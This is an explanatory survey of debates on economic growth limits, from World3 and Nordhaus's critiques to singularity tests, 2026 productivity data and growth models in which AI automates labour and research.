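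Delays cause growth to overshoot a limit instead of slowing in time. A pollutant may take 20 years to harm anyone, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families shrink to replacement size. If emissions grow by 1% a year, they rise by only 22% during a 20-year delay. At 4% a year they more than double, and at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, they increase 190-fold. Very fast growth would therefore make late warnings much more dangerous.

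### From growth to collapse in the standard run

The standard run assumes that society keeps working as it did up to 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, when about 95% of the original resources remain. These would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but use keeps growing, and at 4% growth a year they would last only about 60 years.

As the best deposits run out, industry has to put more of its capital into mining and has less left to invest. Eventually investment no longer covers depreciation, and the industrial base shrinks. Farms then lose fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, and hospitals lose supplies. Population keeps rising for a while because of the delays, then falls as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

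The team tried to prevent the collapse by adding technical improvements, mostly from 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control | Food shortage |
| Recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| Recycling, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
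| All of these together | Land erosion, resource depletion and pollution |
| Technical changes, with population and capital held steady | No collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resources helps little because the extra supply, which would last 250 years at the initial rate of use, lasts only about 16 years when use grows 4% a year. Delay also matters, since shortages of food and resources appear before 2100 if a milder version of the stabilizing policies starts in 2000 instead of 1975.

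These runs support the book's claim that removing one limit can expose another. They are weaker evidence that technology cannot prevent a collapse, because each improvement happens only once while output keeps growing, and exponential growth eventually offsets any one-time improvement. For example, if pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level after output doubles twice, which takes 35 years at 4% growth.

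### Nordhaus's objections and the replies

The economist William Nordhaus, who later tested for signs of an economic singularity, criticized World2 in a 1973 article. In an interview published in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus objected that Forrester assumed population would grow faster as people became richer, although nearly every study had found the opposite. He thought World3 contained the same mistake.

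Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had compared a single relation from the model with data in which other influences were also changing (quoted in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems*, 2018). When all its equations ran together, the model produced birth rates that fell as income rose, roughly as in the data. Nordhaus's objection applies less to World3, where desired family size falls as industrial output per person rises and goes up again only at high incomes.

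Nordhaus had a better case on technology and prices. He said that output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century, but in these models the same inputs always gave the same output. The models also had no prices. In a real economy, a scarce material becomes more expensive, so firms use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else. World3 does make mining more costly as resources run low, but it combines all non-renewable resources into a single stock, so it cannot represent firms replacing a scarce metal with a common one.

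A later Club of Rome model, the World Integrated Model, shows how much prices can matter. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter of a 1982 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a low fixed oil price led to a catastrophic decline in rich countries once the oil ran out. When the price rose gradually, substitutes became available in time.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, defends the modellers on both points. She notes that taxes still do not cover the full social cost of pollution and resource depletion, and that fossil fuels receive subsidies worth 6.5% of world output. This is a good answer on pollution, which mostly harms people other than the polluter, and Nordhaus agreed that markets alone would not clean the air and water. It is less convincing on oil and metals, whose prices can rise without a tax.

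Herrington also says that critics ignored the runs with very optimistic technology. But the 1972 runs leave out the continuing progress that Nordhaus had asked for. Later versions of World3 include technology that adapts to problems as they arise. In Herrington's account of the 2004 technology scenario, the rising cost of this technology eventually causes declines but no collapse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on technical progress, even in the modellers' own framework.

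### How much technical progress is enough?

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduces the dispute to a short equation. Output depends on technology H, labour L, resource use R, land T and capital K:

Y = H L^0.6 R^0.1 T^0.1 K^0.2

Land is fixed, and capital grows in step with output. If population grows at the rate n, resource use falls at the rate μ and technology improves at the rate h, output grows at the rate

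(h + 0.6n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Subtracting population growth gives the growth of output per person:

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Nordhaus sets n at 1% a year and μ at 0.5%. Output per person then rises if technology improves by more than 0.25% a year.

| Technical progress per year | Growth per person | Output per person after a century (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31% | 0.7 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 1.0 |
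| 0.5% | 0.31% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.9 |

Rich countries have managed technical progress of 1% to 2% a year, four to eight times the required rate. Nordhaus writes that slightly below the threshold, societies "decay to extinction", but the decay would be very slow. At 0.24% a year, living standards would take about 5,500 years to halve. Even with no technical progress, they would fall by only about a quarter in a century, far more slowly than in World3's crash. A crash also requires inputs that are hard to replace, or damage that builds up unnoticed.

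Keeping the exponents fixed means assuming that labour and capital can always make up for scarce resources. If they can't, the exponent on resources rises towards 1 as resources become the bottleneck, and the other exponents fall towards zero. The required rate of progress then approaches n + μ, or 1.5% a year, in the middle of the historical range. How easily people can replace scarce resources therefore matters about as much as the pace of invention.

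Nordhaus accepts that prices can signal scarcity but cannot remove it, and that only evidence can settle the question. He also works out a case in which pollution sets a hard limit. Suppose that emissions are a fixed share v of output, nature removes a share α of the accumulated pollution each year, and a stock above P* is catastrophic. The highest output the world can sustain is then

Y* = α P* / v

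In 1992, this formula allowed output to grow by only about another quarter if the threshold was a doubling of carbon dioxide and emissions per unit of output could not be cut. Nordhaus did not think anyone had shown these assumptions to be realistic. In this case, only lower emissions per unit of output can raise the limit, not general technical progress.

### What fifty years of data can show

Meadows and colleagues updated World3 in 1992. According to Nordhaus, food per person in the new baseline run peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% in three decades. In the same run, industrial output per person peaked around 2010. The actual food supply per person has risen since the 1990s.

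The modellers have always said that the dates are not predictions, but others have used data to argue that the world is following the standard run. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) reached this conclusion and put the start of collapse at about 2015, with a sharp fall in industrial output per person. Death rates would rise from 2020, and population would fall after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin, in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2014), said that collapse in 2015 was a big claim to make about a date less than four months away, and the sharp fall in industrial output did not come that year.

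Herrington compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 edition. The run with doubled resources and the run with very strong technical progress fitted best, and the stabilized world fitted worst, but the differences between scenarios were often small. The doubled-resources run ends in collapse while the technology run does not, but their curves nearly coincide until 2020, so the data are little help in predicting which future is coming.

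In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model itself to fit the data. They had a program change 35 of the model's constants one at a time, keep the best change and repeat. The table gives the typical error divided by the average value in the data. For the five series marked with an asterisk, both figures refer to yearly percentage changes instead of levels.

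| Variable and data used | Standard run | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output* (production index) | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person* (calories) | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Pollution* (carbon dioxide in the air) | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Resources* (fossil fuel use) | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person* (education index) | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare (Human Development Index) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
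| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The weighted total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272, but the fit worsened for food, resources and human welfare. For food, the typical error in yearly growth is larger than the average growth.

Some of the new constants are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. The lifetime of industrial capital changes most in relative terms, from 2 years to 15, but this probably just corrects an odd starting value, since the original World3 used 14 years.

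In the recalibrated run, industrial output peaks higher and slightly earlier than in the standard run, at about the present. Food and population also peak higher, but a few years later. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, near the end of the century, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that peak is higher or lower. Resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues saw slower growth in industrial production but no turning point yet, and they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable.

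They also repeat the 1972 book's caveat that the model is valid only until a collapse begins, because people would then change their behaviour. World3 is therefore more useful as a warning about delays than as a forecast of how far output would fall. *Limits to Growth Update*, a post on the blog netzero2050, describes another evaluation that projects the same general pattern unfolding later and more gradually.

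### Growth in policy scenarios

Governments and climate researchers now mostly use scenario tools that assume moderate growth. Barry Hughes, who had worked with the World Integrated Model, later built International Futures, which links population, economy, energy, education and other systems country by country. The user sets the pace of technical progress in the leading economy, and other countries can catch up with it. In the base case, the world economy grows by a few per cent a year, then more slowly later in the century.

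The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five scenarios for the twenty-first century that climate researchers use to project emissions. In their standard economic projections, world output in 2100 is between about 4 and 15 times its 2010 level, which is average growth of about 1.6% to 3.1% a year. In the middle pathway, output grows roughly eightfold, or 2.3% a year. The fastest pathway relies on abundant fossil fuels and rapid catch-up by poorer countries, and its growth also slows in the second half of the century.

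None of the five pathways contains a lasting acceleration, let alone growth of 30% a year. The modellers chose the pace of technical progress in advance and did not let faster growth speed up invention, so this is not evidence against an explosion. The pathways also leave out a collapse like World3's.

### How long could explosive growth last?

Energy sets a limit that does not depend on guesses about mineral deposits. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth, roughly 8,700 times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match the sunlight after

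ln(8,700) / ln(1.3) ≈ 35 years

At 3% a year, it would take about 307 years. Growth of 30% a year could last longer if each unit of output needed less energy. If energy per unit of output falls by a share d each year, energy use is multiplied by 1.3 × (1 − d) each year.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Growth in energy use | Years until it matches sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 35 |
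| 2% | 27% | 37 |
| 10% | 17% | 58 |
| 20% | 4% | 231 |
| 23.1% | 0 | never |

A one-time improvement helps much less, since making everything ten times as efficient adds only about nine years. Even a steady improvement of 10% a year would mean that after 58 years a unit of output used about 1/440 as much energy as today. That might be possible for software or entertainment, but physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for heating, transport and making materials. Economic value could still grow after energy use stopped growing, but more and more of it would have to come from things that need almost no energy.

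Heat would become a problem sooner. Energy from nuclear fission or fusion ends up as heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. After about 16 years of 30% growth, this heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 2.4 watts per square metre. That is about three-fifths of the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Moving industry into space would avoid most of the problem.

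These limits allow an explosion, but only a short one. In the hyperbolic example with B = 0.55, growth reaches 30% a year only when output is 66 times its present level. If energy use rose in proportion to output and came from fission or fusion, its heat would have passed the 1% mark by then. Energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth about five months before the singularity. In a growth mode like the one Hanson expects, with output doubling every month, energy use would reach that level in 13 months if it kept pace with output.

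## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

Four decades after criticizing the computer models that predicted collapse, Nordhaus (2015) asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* what economic statistics would already show if information technology were about to make growth accelerate sharply. The paper defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, slightly below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. Nordhaus looks for changes within the economy that should come before the acceleration, whereas the long-run models extrapolate output.

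Whether rapid progress in computing leads to a singularity depends on how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in how firms produce. Rapid progress is not enough by itself, since the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012 without any lasting acceleration in economic growth. People still need goods such as food that computers cannot supply, and most goods also take labour, energy and materials to produce.

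### Two routes to faster growth

The first route depends on demand. Suppose an economy makes two goods, information and handicrafts, and productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Information then gets about 10% cheaper each year relative to handicrafts. If people buy so much more information that its share of their spending rises, growth in total consumption climbs towards 10%. If they buy only a little more, they end up spending most of their money on handicrafts, and growth falls towards zero. Nordhaus calls the first outcome cost euphoria. The second, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, is known as the cost disease.

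The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides between them. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is exactly one, the larger quantity just offsets the lower price, and spending shares stay the same. Otherwise the ratio of the two shares grows at the rate

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two rates of productivity growth. With σ at 1.25 in the example, this is 2.5% a year. A good with 2.0% of spending would have 2.6% a decade later, which is about what happened to computers in the United States after 2000.

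The revised *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) concludes that a singularity can come only from the supply side, where firms replace labour with capital. On the demand side, even if all spending shifted to the information sector, economic growth would rise only to that sector's rate of 10%.

The same elasticity matters there. Let L be labour and E effective capital, so that a computer twice as fast counts as two. A simple formula for output is

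Y = (½ E^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps labour at one unit and gives output, with capital's share of income in brackets.

| Effective capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 10 | 1.8 (9%) | 3.2 (50%) | 3.6 (61%) |
| 100 | 1.98 (1%) | 10 (50%) | 17 (72%) |
| 1,000 | 2.00 (0.1%) | 32 (50%) | 96 (80%) |

With σ at 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however much capital there is. If labour grew by 1% a year, output would eventually grow by 1% a year too. With σ at 1.25, each tenfold increase in capital multiplies output by more than the last (by 3.6, then 4.6, then 5.7).

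Growth takes off because the economy produces its own capital. As capital's share nears 100%, output becomes proportional to effective capital, as in Hanson's AK model. The number of machines grows at a constant rate in Hanson's model, but in Nordhaus's their quality improves by 10% a year, so the growth rate of their number also rises by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. Output then follows an exponential of an exponential. Kendiukhov points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish this kind of singularity from a finite-time singularity.

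In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and it passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages also rise sharply. Labour gets only a fifth of output in the last row of the table, but that is about 19 units, compared with half a unit in the first row.

### The tests and their results

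Nordhaus ran seven tests in 2015, one for demand and six for supply. His 2017 list also has six supply tests, with two new ones replacing those for capital prices and wages. The next table covers all nine tests. In the table, information capital includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property.

| Test | Sign of a coming singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | shifts to goods that get cheaper | shifted slightly the other way, 1929–2012 | negative |
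| Productivity growth | rises | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | positive, about 2100 |
| Price of capital relative to wages | falls ever faster | fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | negative |
| Capital per unit of output | rises ever faster | fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | negative |
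| Information capital's share of all capital | rises towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | positive, over 100 years |
| Real wages in private business | grow ever faster | grew 2.6% a year in the 1990s, 1.5% in 2000–2013 | negative |
| Elasticity of substitution (new in 2017) | is above one | close to one | ambiguous |
| Hidden productivity growth (new in 2017) | shows up in industries that use computers | no general acceleration | negative |

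The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Nordhaus estimates it at 1.08 for 1948–2014 if technical progress favours capital and labour equally, but at 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. In the model, growth eventually explodes at 1.08 but stays tied to labour at 0.66. The published estimates he reviews also fall on both sides of one. For substitution between computers and other capital, he estimates 0.60 for 2000–2015, because computers' share of the capital stock fell along with their prices.

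Capital's share of income gives the clearest positive result. Nordhaus projects that it will rise by 0.47 percentage points a year and reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But his measure counts all income other than pay as capital income, including depreciation, rent and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement problems, which are unrelated to computers.

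Most of the rise in information capital's share came before 1990. The share would take about 140 years to reach 80% at its average growth rate from 1960 to 2012, and more than 400 years at its rate since 1990. These estimates are very rough, partly because the 80% threshold comes from capital's share of income, which is a different quantity.

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests in 2015 were negative. In 2017, four of the six were negative or ambiguous, and he called the other two weakly positive. The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), again tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near. He offered the tests as an early warning system that others could keep running.

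### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now run such a system. *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators for the United States, including productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. In July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

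The strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business capital. The lab rates an indicator as strong if it falls in the top 5% of the range expected had it stayed near its 2010 level. An indicator can therefore rate as strong by rising at its old pace, without speeding up, and the lab describes both of these as continuing their historical trends. By luck alone, one indicator in five would rate as mild or strong, or between two and three of the twelve. Six did, but several of them are likely to move together.

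Only the rating for real interest rates has changed since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's earlier edition, from neutral to mild. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates before a boom. But rates also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital per unit of output because the expected sign is unclear. Firms might build up capital before output responds, but in a real take-off each unit of capital would produce more and more. Even in the two-input example with σ at 1.25, effective capital per unit of output levels off at 32. The test's negative result is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

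US productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but it is not accelerating as a take-off would require. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures showing that output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The headline 3.6% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.1% and output grew 2.3%. So productivity growth has slowed since 2024, while AI was improving quickly.

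Brynjolfsson nevertheless sees a productivity revival. Fortune (2026) reports that he has found a small group of heavy users who automate whole streams of work with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. Such users were rare in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 5.7% of working hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. Even if AI made those hours a quarter more productive, it would have raised output per hour by only about 1.4% in total by then. Use has grown since, so the effect in 2026 could be larger.

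The share of income going to capital has moved more. BLS (2026) put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% for the end of 2025, then a record low. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47%, which goes to everything else, would reach 80% in about 70 years if it rose by Nordhaus's 0.47 percentage points a year, close to his original date. At the pace of those three quarters it would take about 30 years, but that period is far too short to extrapolate from.

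The wage test is still negative. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity.

Investment has changed the most. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Spending on this scale directly raises the share of information capital. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment had fallen by 2012 but is now back to its level in the early 2000s.

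How much this spending adds to growth is less clear. In *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide 2026), some economists credit AI spending with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others think it added very little. They disagree about imported chips and equipment, which count as investment in the United States but add to output elsewhere. Wachter and Wachter infer what firms expect from how much they invest, and estimate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending planned through 2027. This is good evidence that the firms expect a boom, but they may be wrong, since firms have overinvested before.

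### What the statistics leave out

Official statistics may also miss much of what Silicon Valley produces, as Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77% of information technology. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's software has improved, the gain still appears in the airline's productivity when it fills more seats with the same staff.

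Nordhaus underestimates how much mismeasurement of consumers' purchases could affect growth figures. He puts these purchases at 2.5% of GDP and supposes that the statistics understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. Measured overall growth would then be 0.25 points a year too low, but the paper prints 0.025. He also values Americans' unpaid personal use of the internet at $135 billion in 2015. His inputs (245 million adults, 1.5 hours a day, a third of it personal, and a gain of $9 an hour) give about $400 billion, or 2% of GDP, which adds another 0.1 points a year to growth since 1995.

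Errors of this size would matter a good deal if total factor productivity were growing by 1% a year, but they could not obscure growth that was rising toward 20%. They barely affect the two tests with positive results, because shares of income and of capital do not depend on adjusting prices for quality.

### How much warning the tests could give

Nordhaus's dates assume that the elasticity stays constant. At an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital has to grow about a thousandfold to raise capital's share from 50% to 80%, which takes 50 years at 15% growth a year. But if AI became good enough at whole jobs to raise the elasticity to 5, capital would only have to grow sixfold, which would take 12 years at the same rate. An extrapolation made just before such a change would still give a date around 2100.

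The data also arrive late. The BLS first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. Revisions like this matter little over fifty years, but they could hide the start of a rapid change.

The tests also cover only one mechanism, in which growth accelerates because capital replaces labour while the pace of innovation stays constant. They therefore provide little evidence about AI that speeds up research. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson accepts that the evidence counts against Nordhaus's model but notes that other singularity models are possible.

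*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which two of the tests would mislead. Production generates data, which make machines better at the tasks they already do and able to take over new ones. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour need not be above one at any given time, because the spread of automation to new tasks eventually makes them easy to substitute. If people also reinvest output in more capital, growth still becomes infinite in finite time. Long-run wages stagnate, whereas in Nordhaus's model they soar. The 2026 figures show slow wage growth and a rising capital share, which would fit the early stages of such an economy but also fit an ordinary one in which profits have grown faster than pay.

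## Economic growth models in which AI replaces labour

Nordhaus's tests take the pace of invention as given. Most models of AI and growth instead explain it with the idea production function, which Kremer also used:

dA/dt = h R^ψ A^φ

R is research effort, which replaces total population in Kremer's model because few people in a modern economy do research. As before, A is the level of technology, and a φ below 1 means ideas get harder to find.

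### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, h R^ψ A^(φ−1). It stays constant only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so that

growth of technology = q × growth of research effort, with q = ψ/(1−φ)

In steady growth, q is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

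In a 2020 study quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Research effort therefore has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.3% a year, to keep growth constant. The same study puts q at about 0.32, so 5.3% annual growth in research effort yields technical progress of about 1.7% a year.

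If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. With ψ at 1, its rate would halve in about 19 years and fall by three-quarters in about 57. Slower population growth will probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers, so Davidson considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth.

### When output can buy workers

AI that could do everything workers do would remove this dependence on population. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition under which growth then explodes. Both worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In their formula, labour no longer appears as a separate input:

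Y = A K^β

K is capital, including the computers that run the AI workers. To derive the condition, suppose that output grows at a steady rate g. Capital comes from invested output, so it must also grow at g. If a fixed share of output pays for research, research effort grows at g too, and technology at q g. Output growth is then

g = q g + β g = (q + β) g

A positive g satisfies this only if q + β is exactly 1. If the sum is lower, growth fades away. If it is higher, growth keeps accelerating and reaches a finite-time singularity. The condition for an explosion is therefore

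q + β > 1

With q at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68. If doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output at a given level of technology, β is 1 and the condition easily holds. Fixed natural resources lower β, but it would still be 0.8 if land and resources each had the exponent of 0.1 that Nordhaus used in 1992.

If AI did all the research but people still did the other work, β would be only capital's ordinary share of income, about 0.35. The sum would be 0.67, and growth would not explode. In a review of such models, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

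The Foundation for American Innovation objects that explosive growth follows trivially from a knife-edge assumption about returns to capital. But the condition for explosive growth is an inequality, so it doesn't require an exact value. With β at 0.8, q could fall from 0.32 to just above 0.2 and growth would still be explosive.

The foundation's other objection, that it expects q to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, is stronger because the estimate of 0.32 comes from human research at past levels of technology. AI might also change the kind of research that firms do. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), heavy automation can push firms towards small improvements, because rivals' inventions arrive sooner and cut short the profits from a big invention.

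### Which tasks do machines take over?

A model in which a single stock of capital replaces all labour leaves out the period when machines can do only some tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled that period in 2017. The economist Matt Clancy used their model in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, to explain why a century of automation had not accelerated growth.

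In Clancy's version, every invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each task needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks, which then have about 1% more workers. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2% a year.

If machines suddenly took over half of all research tasks and the displaced researchers retrained, the remaining tasks would have twice the staff and take half the time. By the same reasoning, automating 90% of tasks at once would make progress ten times as fast. But this speedup would happen only once, and progress would then slow as research became harder.

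| Machines take over | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| A small share of tasks each year | can stay steady |
| Many tasks at once, then no more | rises temporarily |
| Nearly all tasks, but the rest are essential | can stay limited by the rest |
| All tasks in production and research | can become infinite in finite time |

Growth can thus stay ordinary even when machines do nearly every task, and explode once they do them all. Later disagreements have mostly been about whether, and how quickly, machines will take over the last tasks.

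### The forecasts of 2021 and 2023

Cotra put the probability of AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson wrote his 2021 report to check whether economics ruled out this forecast, and concluded that it did not, for three reasons. AI could restart the historical feedback between ideas and people. Standard models of modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Finally, growth has risen greatly before, which is relevant even for someone who trusts none of these models.

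Davidson also considered many objections, including that 30% growth is far outside the observed range and that no part of the economy yet shows it. In the most recent survey of experts he found, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey had no questions about explosive growth or AI, so it doesn't show that the experts had considered and rejected the idea.

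Accounts of his probabilities differ. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) says he put the chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for such growth by 2100 at more than 30%. If both are accurate, his overall probability of explosive growth this century was around 10%.

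Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident. The first of their three arguments, the condition q + β > 1, shows whether growth accelerates but not how soon. Their second argument concerns speed and doesn't require technical progress. An economy can buy AI workers as fast as it can pay for them, so its growth rate depends on their price. They estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year.

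The result is sensitive to the price of hardware. At $150,000 per worker, their formula would give growth of only 6%. They also assume that machines lose far less than 30% of their value a year. If all capital lost 20% a year, growth in the $15,000 case would be 10%. On the other hand, they hold hardware prices constant, although these have been falling for decades.

Their third argument is that automating most jobs within a few years would raise output so much that growth would be explosive for a while, even if it slowed later.

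They then reviewed nine counterarguments, including scarce land and energy, a preference for goods made by people, and the difficulty of making AI behave as intended. They found many of them weak, mostly because critics had not worked out how much a given obstacle would slow growth. They took regulation more seriously but thought it would need lasting global cooperation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gave an 80% chance that AI able to match people at most or all tasks arrives this century and a 65% chance of explosive growth if it does, which together imply a 52% chance.

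These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI. That progress should make anyone think such AI is more likely to arrive this century, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to growth afterwards.

### What free work is worth

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links" will slow the acceleration. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of inventions, including electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year despite these inventions.

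Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the argument into a formula. It uses an elasticity of substitution σ, as Nordhaus's model does, but here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose that half of all spending goes on tasks that AI will take over and half on other tasks. Call the amounts of work done F and P, and start both at 1. With σ at 0.5, output Y follows

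1/Y = ½ × 1/F + ½ × 1/P

If F becomes infinite, so that half of all tasks are free, the first term disappears. Output Y only doubles, from 1 to 2, because every product still needs the other half of the tasks. This is the same ceiling as in Nordhaus's example with σ at 0.5.

For other values, let m be the share of spending that goes on the tasks that do not become free. Output rises by the factor

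(1/m)^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, which makes the gains smaller than a higher value would. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so making it free would add less than 1% to output. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and making it free would add about 19%.

The formula keeps the same workers and machines on the other tasks, but those that had done the free tasks would now be available for other work. If they moved and were just as productive there, the remaining half of the economy would have twice the resources, and output would double again. In general, the factor becomes (1/m)^(1/(1−σ)). The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

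| Share of spending on tasks not yet free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, resources move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Output stays finite in every row, but its limit rises without bound as the remaining share approaches zero. Whether people can change jobs matters as much as σ. In the cognitive work example, moving the displaced workers into the remaining jobs would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%. The gain would not rise further because the economy would then be short of machines for the tasks that machines already did.

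Besiroglu said in the debate that AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if it could not do a quarter of tasks. According to the table, this requires a σ between about 0.4 and 0.7 if resources move. That is higher than Jones and Tonetti's value but still below 1, so the claim is compatible with weak links. A 16-fold rise would be explosive growth if it took ten years (32% a year), but not if it took fifty (6% a year).

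### How fast the human share has to shrink

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how fast automation has progressed. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge when machines took over each one. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity over that period would have been lost if machines had improved but had not taken over any new tasks.

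These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The 87% becomes 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, and the 134% would mean that productivity had fallen. In the main calculation, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that lower bound drops to 0.1 percentage points.

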